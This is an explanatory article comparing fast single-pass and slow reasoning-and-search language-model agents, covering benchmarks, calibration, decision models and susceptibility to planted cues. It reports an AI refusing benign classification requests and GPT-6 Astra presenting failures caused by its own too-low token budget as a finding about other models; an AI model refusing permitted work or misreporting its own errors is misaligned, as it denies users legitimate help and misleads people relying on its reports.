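# How fast and slow language-model agents differ in reliability, persuasion and susceptibility to manipulation

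## What makes an agent fast or slow

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of text) joined to software that lets it act. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call that software the harness, which builds the prompts, calls outside tools and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. Agents answer questions, grade other models' work, browse the web and make purchases. They differ widely in how much work they do before they answer or act. A fast agent does so after a single pass, with no written reasoning and no search. A slow agent first reasons in many steps and, in its full form, also looks up sources. This difference bears on how often an agent is right, whether a reader can check its claims, and how easily a rating, an argument or a planted sentence changes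 what it does.

Suppose a user asks a fast agent and a slow agent whether taking vitamin C every day prevents colds. The fast agent reads the question and any instructions from its operator, then answers from what the model learned in training with something like "not for most people". If it runs on a decision model, which gives a probability for each allowed option without generating text, it might return 0.15 for "true" and 0.85 for "false". Only the decision model answers in a single pass, because a model that writes text needs one pass for every token (a word or part of a word). The text model still counts as fast if it writes nothing between the question and the answer.

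The slow agent reads the question too, then its own notes, a list of search results and several web pages. It might first write that "prevents" could mean fewer colds or shorter ones, then search for trials of each. It might then open a review, find that the review treats athletes separately, and search again. It returns a paragraph with a qualified verdict and links.

### Reasoning, retrieval and the number of actions

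The slow agent in this example writes reasoning, retrieves documents, and takes many actions. An agent can do any of these without the others.

Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates before its answer. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) explain why they help in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*. The model predicts the next token throughout, but reasoning tokens let it reach the answer in smaller steps, each of which may make the correct answer more probable. A standard example is the puzzle in which a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but writing out the sum (if the ball costs x, then 2x + 1.00 = 1.10) gives 5 cents. Many current models have a "reasoning effort" setting, from none to high, that controls how much they reason before answering.

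Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input. It supplies information that the model lacks and cannot work out by reasoning, such as the result of a trial published last week. Plaat and colleagues point out that a model's parameters cannot contain anything written after its training text was fixed, or the contents of a specialized database that the text left out. The bat-and-ball problem needs no retrieval because the question contains all the information required to solve it.

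The number of actions an agent takes also varies independently of how much it reasons. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) gave the same shopping task to agents with reasoning switched off and agents with reasoning set high. The agents had to choose one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery store. An agent can therefore be fast at each of many actions, or write pages of reasoning before a single click.

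| Reasoning | Search | What happens with the vitamin C question |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent answers at once from its parameters |
| Yes | No | The agent separates prevention from shortening and weighs what it absorbed in training, but consults no outside source |
| No | Yes | The harness runs a search and puts the top pages in the input, and the model answers straight from them |
| Yes | Yes | The agent decides what to look for, reads, searches again where the pages disagree, and cites what it used |

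The first and last rows differ in both reasoning and search, so comparing them cannot show which made the difference. Comparing the last two rows may not isolate the effect of reasoning either. In what Plaat and colleagues call adaptive retrieval, the model decides when and how to search, so switching on reasoning may also change which documents it receives.

### System 1, System 2 and their critics

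The terms "fast" and "slow" come from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized them. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book in Scientific American, contrasts looking at a picture of an angry woman with solving a multiplication problem, which tenses the muscles and widens the pupils. Kahneman attributes quick, automatic responses to System 1 and effortful mental work to System 2, names he credits to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

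Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, discouraged the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich had used earlier, because they suggest that exactly two systems underlie the two forms of thinking. They wrote of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead, and kept very few defining features. Type 1 processing runs autonomously and does not need working memory. Type 2 processing needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from what they take to be real. They treated the other features usually used to contrast the two types, including speed, as typical correlates. Among the fallacies they listed were the beliefs that fast thinking must be Type 1 and that Type 1 thinking is always to blame for bias.

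Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. One of their objections was that the properties assigned to each system do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, pointed out that six either-or properties, such as quick or slow and conscious or unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but a theory in which the properties always occur together permits only two. They also denied that deliberate judgments are generally more accurate. For example, people can intuitively or deliberately follow the rule of picking the tennis player whose name they recognize, and this rule predicted Wimbledon matches at least as well as the official rankings.

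Evans and Stanovich replied that no theorist had claimed perfect alignment, and that a single property that is both necessary and sufficient would be enough to separate two types. Their better argument comes from experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. People accept 71% of invalid arguments with a believable conclusion but only 10% of those with an unbelievable one. Time pressure makes their judgments less logically accurate and more influenced by belief. If time pressure only made the task harder, it should cause more random errors, not a stronger bias in one direction. But a 2013 commentary, *Only One?*, found their final model hard to distinguish from the single-process account it opposed, and De Neys has since disputed the assumption that there are some responses intuition cannot produce.

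The lesson of the dispute for software is that a label such as "fast" is not enough alone to predict an agent's accuracy or bias. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because an operator can look up whether an agent had reasoning switched on and whether it fetched documents, while a psychologist has to infer the process from behavior.

Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments from hostile ones, a distinction that applies well to agents. Quick responses serve people reasonably well in a benign environment, where cues are useful and well practised and nobody exploits the people who rely on them. An environment becomes hostile when others work out which cues trigger quick responses and arrange them for their own advantage, as supermarkets do in their floor layouts. Much of the web that agents browse is hostile in this sense.

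AI researchers have adopted the older labels but disagree on how to apply them. Plaat and colleagues place a plain language model under System 1 and step-by-step methods under System 2. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) also treats language models as System 1 by design, because they rely on statistical associations learned from large bodies of text. But Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", since they produce text one token at a time and can reason in writing. Plaat and colleagues compare a plain model with one that has reasoning added, while Roitman compares it with decision models, which are also sold as System One models. A chatbot with reasoning switched off is therefore System 1 for Plaat and colleagues and System 2 for Roitman. Roitman and Halimeh and colleagues both present the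 terms as an analogy and do not claim that the software contains human cognitive systems.

### How to measure whether a cue sways an agent

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If an agent's answer changes after someone adds a popularity badge, the badge may not have caused the change.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two causes. They tested fifteen judges, seven of them LLM judges (language models that decide which of several answers is better) and eight of them decision models doing the same job. Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. Most alterations add or change something that should not matter, for example a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Three quantities follow:

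- The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added.
- Repetition noise is the share that change when the same prompt is merely sent again.
- Excess flips are the flip rate minus the repetition noise.

A judge might change 5% of its verdicts when a prompt is repeated (its repetition noise) and 15% when a cue is added (its flip rate). Only the excess of 10 percentage points is evidence that the cue had an effect.

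Correcting for chance flips can reverse a ranking. The median decision model looked more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by flip rate alone, but in only three when measured by the excess over chance flips. This is because chance flips had raised the LLM judges' flip rates, whereas decision models almost never change a verdict on repetition.

The excess slightly understates the effect on an unsteady judge, because a chance flip can undo a flip that the cue caused. If the two kinds of flip occur independently, a cue that would by itself overturn about 11% of verdicts produces an excess of 10 points when repetition noise is 5%. Noise also makes results harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. One decision model, Solar Decide, changed about a tenth of its verdicts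 on repeated prompts from one of the two question sets, and seven of its twelve tests were unclear.

An excess also doesn't show whether the cue did harm. The median decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the researchers attached an invented citation to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when they attached it to the better one. The models were marking down the answer with the citation in both cases, but a test that attached it only to the worse answer would have made this look like good judgment.

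Experiments on agents that shop or browse often use a control group instead. Halimeh and colleagues randomly assigned agents to a plain store or to one with a nudge (a design feature that steers choices without removing any option) and compared the groups' choices. Random variation affects both groups alike, but researchers cannot tell from the comparison which individual choices the nudge changed.

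### Calibration

Some agents attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right.

An agent that checks 100 claims might give 60 of its verdicts a confidence of 90% and get 48 of those (80%) right. It might give the other 40 a confidence of 60% and get 24 of those (60%) right. The agent is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and calibrated in the second. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps weighted by group size, which here gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. On one question set, Lukassen and colleagues found that Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but right 67% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.25. The best models they tested scored 0.07 on the same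 questions.

A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. Roitman points out that if 60% of incoming emails are spam, a filter that assigns 60% to every email is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them. Good calibration does not protect against irrelevant cues either, since the better-calibrated decision models in the judging experiment were no less biased.

An agent that writes text does not provide such a number directly. One can ask it to state its confidence, which Roitman considers notoriously unreliable, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Estimating the share of "yes" answers within 5 points, with 95% confidence, may take 385 repetitions (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², rounded up). Even then, the count measures how consistent the agent is, so an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time would appear completely certain.

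### Why two different models make a poor comparison

Reasoning models are often newer and more capable than the models people compare them with. A difference between the two may come from reasoning, but it may equally come from more training data, a larger network or better training.

In the judging experiment, Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers. The two LLM judges from 2024 had excesses of 37 and 21 points, while none of the five from 2026 had an excess above 6. Something other than reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement, because all five newer judges did better but only two require hidden reasoning, which the researchers set to low effort. Comparing an old model with a new reasoning model could therefore mislead someone into crediting the reasoning.

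A cleaner design changes the reasoning setting while keeping the same model. Halimeh and colleagues ran six models from three providers with reasoning either off or high, totaling 3,600 agents and 21,600 product choices. They also checked that the high setting improved performance on a task known to demand deliberate thought. Because the model and what the agents could look up stayed the same, differences between the two settings concern reasoning.

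Comparing a decision model with the language model it was built from only partly isolates the cause of any gap between them. Two of the decision models in the judging experiment, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which also served as an LLM judge, so a different starting model cannot explain a gap. The extra training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation and the way the verdict is read out still could, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these factors.

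## How a single pass produces an answer, and how often it is right

A fast agent runs either on an ordinary language model with reasoning switched off or on a decision model. Both usually start with the same computation, in which the software splits the prompt into tokens and the network processes them together in one pass to score every token that could come next. They differ in how the software uses those scores.

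### A language model with reasoning switched off

The software writes text by picking one token according to the scores, adding it to the prompt and running the network again. With reasoning switched off, the first token is part of the answer. If the answer opens with "No", the model produced that verdict in one pass, and any explanation that follows can't affect it.

A developer who needs only the verdict can stop after that pass and read the probabilities directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, did this with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each option a short label such as A, B or C, ended the prompt where the answer would begin, and recorded z_k, the logarithm of the probability of label k as the next token. This formula then rescales the values so that the options sum to 1:

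p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the options on offer. For the question whether taking vitamin C every day prevents colds, the numbers might look like this:

| Option | Probability of the label as next token | z_k | p(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.06 |
| B: false | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.75 |
| C: only for some people | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.19 |

The three labels together have 80% of the probability, and the other 20% goes to tokens that are not labels, such as the first word of a sentence. Dividing by 0.80 raises "false" from 0.60 to 0.75. After this division, the three values always add up to 1, even if all three answers are wrong.

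For closed models such as GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, Chen and colleagues had the model write a number for each option, then divided each number by the total. This is slower because GPT-6 Luna wrote about 40 tokens per request. It also measures something slightly different, because the numbers are the model's written estimates of its confidence.

### A decision model

The developer sends a decision model one or more typed questions and a state, the material to judge, such as an email, a web page, or a record of what an agent has done so far. In the format Chen and colleagues use, a question can be yes/no, a choice among 2 to 255 options, or a score on 2 to 10 ordered levels. In one of their examples, about a software vulnerability, the decision model Jev assigned a probability of 1.00 to an attack over the network. For severity, it put most of the probability on level 4 (0.76) and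 level 3 (0.19).

Ordinary code then acts on the numbers. In a customer-support example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while the application checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. Jev evaluates each question in a request independently and in parallel, which saves time but does not ensure that the answers are consistent.

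Developers build these models in several ways. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, mention reading the label scores of a language model, as above, and training a separate output layer for decisions. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, describes a model called CLM, which turns the state and each option into lists of numbers and scores each option by how similar its list is to the state's. Hou also points out that, however the model is built, a well-formed reply does not show that the model used the relevant evidence, and it leaves no text for anyone to inspect.

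### The releases of autumn 2026

The startup TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access in mid-September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), described it as two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing language models of similar intelligence, and wrote that it "can't hallucinate". Cornelißen (2026) objected in *Jev* that the design prevents type errors but not hallucinations. If a developer allows three options, Jev cannot return a fourth, but it can still assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one.

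OpenAI released a beta of its Decisions API, an interface through which other programs call a model, in early October. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found it very similar to Jev, with the same three question types. Unlike Jev, it accepted images, and it cost 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for Jev. OpenAI opened it to all developers on 22 October. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers up to ten times faster than the same model does through the company's text interface. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that a request can hold up to 400 questions.

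Microsoft made Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, according to Chen and colleagues. By November, Li and colleagues could test 16 open decision models with 0.4 to 31 billion parameters, from developers including Perplexity, Cloudflare and H2O.ai.

### Accuracy on single decisions

Chen and colleagues published System1-Arena in October 2026. It contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources and 138 interactive environments, and they used it to compare 30 models. Most questions (78,362) ask for a single judgment about a given input, such as whether a message is phishing, whether a patch fixes a bug, or which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days. No model searched for anything, so the results concern reasoning and differences between models, not retrieval.

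| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Median time | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 72.6% | 0.349 | 321 ms | $0.05 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | None | 70.9% | 0.369 | 304 ms | $0.04 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | None | 68.6% | 0.424 | 140 ms | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Off | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1,276 ms | $0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Off | 73.9% | 0.474 | 60 ms | Run locally |
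| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 70.2% | 0.391 | 105 ms | Run locally |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 2,048 tokens | 75.6% | 0.430 | Not reported | Run locally |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lowest effort | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2,293 ms | $10.38 |

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities. It is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). In the vitamin C example, the score is 0.10 if "false" is right and 1.23 if "only for some people" is right. A model that put all its probability on "false" would score 0 if right and 2 if wrong, so confident errors raise the score heavily. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was more accurate than Jev but had a worse (higher) Brier score. It gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions.

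Only the two Qwen3.8-27B rows isolate the effect of reasoning. A few hundred reasoning tokens per question raised the model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so its overconfidence grew from about 11 points to about 22. Very short reasoning can lower accuracy. With a limit of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, perhaps because the limit cut the reasoning off before it reached a conclusion.

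Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.5 points higher than Jev, but this test can't show how much of that lead comes from reasoning, because Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, cannot run without it. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model than Luna, scored 77.4% with reasoning off, which is higher than Qwen3.8-27B scored with reasoning on. This suggests that a good part of the leading models' advantage comes from the models themselves rather than from reasoning.

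Changing only the interface also affects results. The Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna use the same underlying model, and neither reasoned in this test, but the Decisions API was 2.6 points less accurate. On subjective judgments, it scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Luna scored 69.0%. The Decisions API's probabilities were still better overall. Microsoft-Decision-1, by contrast, was 5.6 points more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B, the model Microsoft started from.

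### Speed and price

Jev's median time was a quarter of GPT-6 Luna's. Grok 4.7, the slowest model in the comparison, took 21 times as long as Jev, so the results do not support Almeida's figure of two orders of magnitude for speed. OpenAI's figure of up to ten times faster is better supported, by times of 140 and 1,276 milliseconds. All these times include network and provider delays. Jev was about 200 times cheaper than Opus 5.5 but less than three times cheaper than Luna.

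A single pass saves time mostly by not writing text. When Chen and colleagues ran models on their own hardware, ordinary language models with reasoning off took 21 to 105 milliseconds to produce label probabilities, while decision models took 41 to 228. Hou also found that generating a single token takes little longer than making a direct decision, while long responses take much longer. A developer who already runs an open language model can therefore get the same speed without a decision model, though the probabilities are often less trustworthy.

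Whether a slower model's extra accuracy is worth its price depends on how much harm a mistake does. With one question per request and a mix of tasks like the benchmark's, Opus 5.5 would answer about 85 more questions correctly than Jev in every 1,000, for $10.33 more. That is about 12 cents per mistake avoided, which is trivial for a medical referral but too much for sorting millions of log entries.

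Speed can also matter because a slow model acts on an outdated view of a changing scene. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with browser games that kept running while the model decided. Delays of up to 1.1 seconds per decision caused no measurable loss of progress for decision models, so deciding a few hundred milliseconds faster would have made no measurable difference in those games.

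### Why errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions

An agent that shops or operates a computer makes many decisions in a row. If it gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would finish 20 steps 36% of the time. At 68% per step, it would finish 10 steps 2% of the time.

In real tasks, an agent can recover from some mistakes, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts. But a mistake also changes what the agent sees afterwards, and may leave it on a page where the right move is harder to find. A test on recorded steps does not measure this, because every question starts from a history that the model under test did not produce.

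Chen and colleagues measured how often models completed whole tasks in 127 environments, including web shops, customer service, coding, robotics and games. At each step, the harness listed the available actions and carried out the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The four small decision models, with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. The best open language model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 32.9%.

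This gap is between small and large fast agents, since Gemma-4-31B also ran with reasoning off. Ordinary language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also did poorly, all scoring below 6%, while the decision model Decision-2.0-Vega-27B scored 26.5% and Jev 17.4%. Chen and colleagues give no such results for Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a leading reasoning model would have done.

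Accuracy on single steps did not predict success over a whole task. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8% on recorded steps, but succeeded in 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of complete tasks. The scoring explains part of this. Vega and Jev gave no answer to more than 13% of the recorded-step questions, which counted as errors, while Qwen3.5-9B answered all of them. Vega and Jev must have been right on roughly 78% of the questions they answered. In the complete tasks they almost always gave an answer, so their higher accuracy showed in the results. The difference between Vega and Jev remains unexplained.

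Psychological experiments show other ways models fail over a sequence of decisions. Hou gave several models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. Jev scored 28.5% and the best open model 32.1%, compared with 25% for guessing and 48.9% for a reference baseline. In another task, the models could uncover information without penalty before choosing a route. Three of the four open decision models stopped immediately in every episode and earned nothing. "Stop" was always the first option on the list, so Hou suggests that a preference for the first option may be partly responsible.

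Training a model for decisions does not necessarily make it worse at long tasks. Lin and colleagues had models play games from screenshots. In one set of games, three decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B achieved 22% to 33% of the possible progress, while the other models, including Qwen3.8-27B itself, achieved at most 9.7% with reasoning off. But in the text environments, Vega did no better than its base model, Qwen3.8-27B.

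### Reordered options and missing answers

A fast agent that picks from a list of options should pick the same one whatever their order, and should give some sign when none is right. Li and colleagues tested for both in SO-Arena, a benchmark of 2,919 tasks in 11 domains published in November 2026. They compared 21 models and measured the reliability of 18 decision models.

For the first test they presented each question in its original order and in 12 other orders. A is the share of reorderings in which the model keeps its original choice, and p_e is the share that random picking would produce. Stability is then

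S = (A − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

With four options, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.25, so a model that keeps its choice in 85% of reorderings scores (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8. Random picking scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1, even if the model is consistently wrong. Fourteen of the 18 models scored above 0.8. Three, including the OpenAI Decisions API, scored between 0.68 and 0.72, and the smallest model, Laya, scored 0.35. One model, Jeva-4B, scores 1 by design because it processes each option separately, so the order cannot affect it. Models changed their choice far more often on questions they had originally got wrong, so a developer could treat a choice that changes with the order as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

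For the second test Li and colleagues presented each of 597 questions twice, once intact and once with the correct option removed. They also obtained from the model a probability that no correct option was present. Take one intact copy and one incomplete copy at random. The AUC is the probability that the incomplete copy gets the higher value, and the score is

N = 2 × AUC − 1

A model that ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time has N = 0.6, and a model that guesses has N = 0. The results ranged from near 0 to about 0.8. N matters because the formula that turns scores into probabilities makes the options' probabilities sum to 1 whether or not any option is right. If a support system offers "billing", "delivery" and "returns" and a customer reports a data leak, a model with a low N gives the software no usable sign that the message belongs elsewhere.

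The overall reliability score, R = √(S × N), is the geometric mean of S and N, and is zero if either one is no better than chance. A model with S = 0.8 and N = 0.6 scores 0.69. If N drops to 0.1, R drops to 0.28, although the ordinary average would still be 0.45. A consistent model therefore still scores low if it fails to detect missing answers.

The most capable decision model ranked seventh in reliability. The most reliable, JevAny-27B, ranked eighth in capability, and Jev ranked second in reliability and sixth in capability. Stability mostly rose with capability, but the ability to notice a missing answer (N) was only loosely related to it. Jev, JevAny-27B and Kev-27B each scored higher on N than all four of the most capable decision models, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when the developer's list of answers is incomplete.

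A model limited to fixed options may still refuse to answer. The OpenAI Decisions API refused some requests, including one that only asked it to classify a step in a harmful piece of reasoning and another that asked it to pick the reason for a visit on a patient portal.

### Where reasoning models lead

Li and colleagues ranked capability mainly on the hardest tasks in each domain. With reasoning set to medium, GPT-6 Sol scored 82.3 and GPT-6 Luna 79.7. The best decision models, GLiDE and KnowLine-31B, both scored 70.2. Jev scored 60.4 and the OpenAI Decisions API 53.6. The Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, so the 26-point gap between them comes from reasoning and the interface together. In System1-Arena, where Luna did not reason, the gap was 2.6 points. The tasks differ, but this suggests that reasoning accounts for most of the gap on hard tasks.

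The lead varies widely across domains. The table, which leaves out the easiest tasks in most domains, gives Luna's score, the difference between two decision models and Luna, and the change when a third model, StartLux Auto, always reasons instead of never reasoning.

| Domain | GPT-6 Luna with reasoning | GLiDE (27B) | StartLux Instant (4B) | Effect of reasoning on StartLux Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
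| Sentiment and emotion | 84.8 | +4.8 | +3.0 | −2.2 |
| Knowledge and common sense | 90.0 | +5.0 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Judging relevance of documents | 76.5 | −5.8 | −8.2 | +1.8 |
| Intent and routing | 79.5 | +0.1 | −8.9 | +2.0 |
| Safety | 75.2 | +4.0 | −7.1 | +3.4 |
| Checking whether a task is complete | 98.2 | +0.9 | −22.9 | +7.3 |
| Using tools | 75.8 | −3.6 | −11.2 | +2.6 |
| Using websites | 64.4 | +3.1 | −28.8 | +1.8 |
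| Science | 91.3 | −21.3 | −27.3 | +12.0 |
| Code | 88.6 | −25.7 | −26.4 | +5.7 |
| Mathematics | 100.0 | −26.7 | −38.3 | +41.7 |

Luna leads GLiDE by a wide margin only in mathematics, science and code, where the answer depends on a chain of intermediate results. GLiDE is ahead by at least half a point in five of the other eight domains. Li and colleagues say decision models also perform comparably at judging relevance, but the 95% confidence intervals for both models lie entirely below zero there, so Luna has at least a small lead.

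The last column is the better measure of what reasoning adds, because it compares reasoning settings within one model. Reasoning raised StartLux Auto's score from 50.8 to 92.5 in mathematics but by only 5.7 points in code, so much of Luna's lead in code may come from Luna being a stronger model. On tasks that involve using tools and websites, a larger and newer network raised scores by about 24 to 26 points on average, far more than reasoning did.

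A task with a broad label such as "checking" may still require step-by-step work. In 20 of the tasks, a household simulation takes two objects out of their proper places and later puts back both, one or neither. The model has to trace the whole history to say whether everything was in place at certain earlier moments, such as whenever an appliance was switched on, and whether it was in place at the end. GPT-6 Luna and GLiDE got all 20 right. Jev got 20% right, no better than guessing among the four options.

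System1-Arena suggests the same, although it compares different models. Jev and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within two points of each other in safety and in judging retrieved material. Opus 5.5 led by 16 to 18 points in code, structured data and forecasting. Forecasting was the hardest domain for most models, and even Opus 5.5 was right only 61.6% of the time.

Reasoning also makes an agent much slower. On one Nvidia H100 chip, StartLux Instant took an average of 35 milliseconds per task. StartLux Auto, a model of the same size that decides when to reason, averaged 3.1 seconds, and the slowest 1% of its tasks took about 22 seconds or more. Auto scored 38 points higher on hard mathematics problems but lower on checking and tool use, so its overall score was almost the same, at 58.6 compared with 59.0 for Instant.

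## What reasoning and searching add, and where they fail

A slow agent spends its extra time in a loop. It splits the question into parts, writes a search query, chooses among the results, reads, updates a draft, and decides whether to continue or answer. Each step builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can reach the answer even if the agent performs every later step correctly.

### The loop, step by step

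The agent might split the question of whether daily vitamin C prevents colds into two smaller ones, asking whether people who take it catch fewer colds and whether their colds are shorter. If it leaves out whether athletes differ from everyone else, later steps are unlikely to fill the gap, because the agent writes its search queries from these smaller questions. The answer could then mislead a marathon runner even if everything in it is correct.

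The wording of a query also affects what an agent finds. "Proof that vitamin C prevents colds" will tend to bring up pages that support the claim, while "vitamin C colds randomized trials" leaves the answer open. An agent that uses the first query may mistake the agreement among its results for a consensus.

The agent then chooses which results to open, often from little more than titles and short extracts. It might pick a supplement seller's page over a medical review, or a page written to deceive it. It might open three news articles about the same trial and count them as three independent confirmations. When it reads a page, it can mistake a finding about shorter colds for one about fewer colds, or miss a qualification further down.

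The agent then updates its draft or notes. A language model keeps no memory between calls, and van Duijn and colleagues list managing the agent's state as one of the harness's jobs. In a long task, the harness may give the model a summary instead of the full pages. If the summary keeps "fewer colds" but drops "in athletes", the model will treat the broader claim as established unless it opens the page again.

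*Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of loss in investment advice. Four language models each condensed a section of the quarterly reports of the 100 largest US stocks into 20 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash then recommended buying, holding or selling each stock, once from the summary and once from the full text. A changed recommendation could mean that the summary had lost something important. But Gemini also changed about 11% of its recommendations when it read the same full text again, so only changes beyond that rate are evidence of loss.

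Deciding when to stop is difficult because the agent has to judge its draft using the same notes that may have misled it. It can stop before checking an important part or keep searching without learning anything new. Early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models complained of both problems, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. These anecdotes don't show how often either problem occurs.

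Finally, the agent writes its answer, and may leave out a doubt or an obstacle that it met on the way.

One error can pass through several of these steps, as happened in a real research task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do work normally done by staff at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. One task included a pilot experiment on other language models, for which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, set the token budget (the limit on how much text each tested model could produce) too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

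The size of the distortion depends on how the experimenter scores missing answers. If a model would have been right 70% of the time, but 22% of its runs end without an answer for reasons unrelated to difficulty, counting those runs as wrong lowers its score to 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%. More runs under the same limit would make this score more precise without correcting the error. GPT-6 Astra needed to check the setup to find out why so many answers were missing.

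### What reasoning adds

When Li and colleagues switched reasoning on in StartLux Auto, the model got much better at mathematics but slightly worse at judging sentiment and emotion. In an earlier experiment, *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to answer in either an intuitive or a deliberate style. They wrote one example for each of ten mental shortcuts described by Kahneman, then used GPT-4o to expand these into 2,000 questions, each with an answer in both styles. An expert reviewed and modified about a fifth of the responses.

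One training question was whether a fasting diet is effective. The intuitive answer was that it obviously is, because it is very popular and celebrities swear by it. The deliberate answer was that effectiveness depends on scientific evidence, a person's health and whether they can keep to the diet. For the fast version of a model, the researchers marked the intuitive answer as preferred and the deliberate one as rejected, and they reversed the labels for the slow version. The training taught a way of responding and was not meant to add knowledge.

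GPT-4o had made the deliberate answers much longer than the intuitive ones, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o adjust the lengths until the intuitive answers averaged 82 tokens and the deliberate ones 84. This made it less likely that the models would simply learn to write longer or shorter answers.

Ziabari and colleagues then tested the models on ten sets of questions: six on arithmetic, two on common sense and two on manipulating symbols, such as joining the last letters of several words. The slow versions did better than the fast ones at arithmetic and symbols. On those questions they also beat the original models, even when the researchers prompted the original models to reason step by step. The fast versions did better at commonsense questions and wrote shorter responses. The researchers also trained seven intermediate versions on different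 mixtures of the two styles. Accuracy changed in a consistent direction from the fastest version to the slowest, which makes it less likely that the difference came from one unlucky training run.

The result fits what each task requires. An arithmetic problem has intermediate steps to write down, but a question about where people usually keep clean plates has none. The familiar answer to the second question is probably right, and deliberation may lead the model to give too much weight to unusual cases.

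The experiment is weaker evidence about today's reasoning settings. Both versions wrote text, so neither was strictly a fast agent. The model first responded freely, then received its own response with instructions for putting the answer in the required format, so even the fast version could draw on text it had already written. The training also changed more than the amount of reasoning, because the preferred answers differed in tone and in how readily they accepted a shortcut.

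### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Overthinking means reasoning past the point where it helps. It can waste time without changing the answer, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability a. Further reasoning corrects a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × g − a × b

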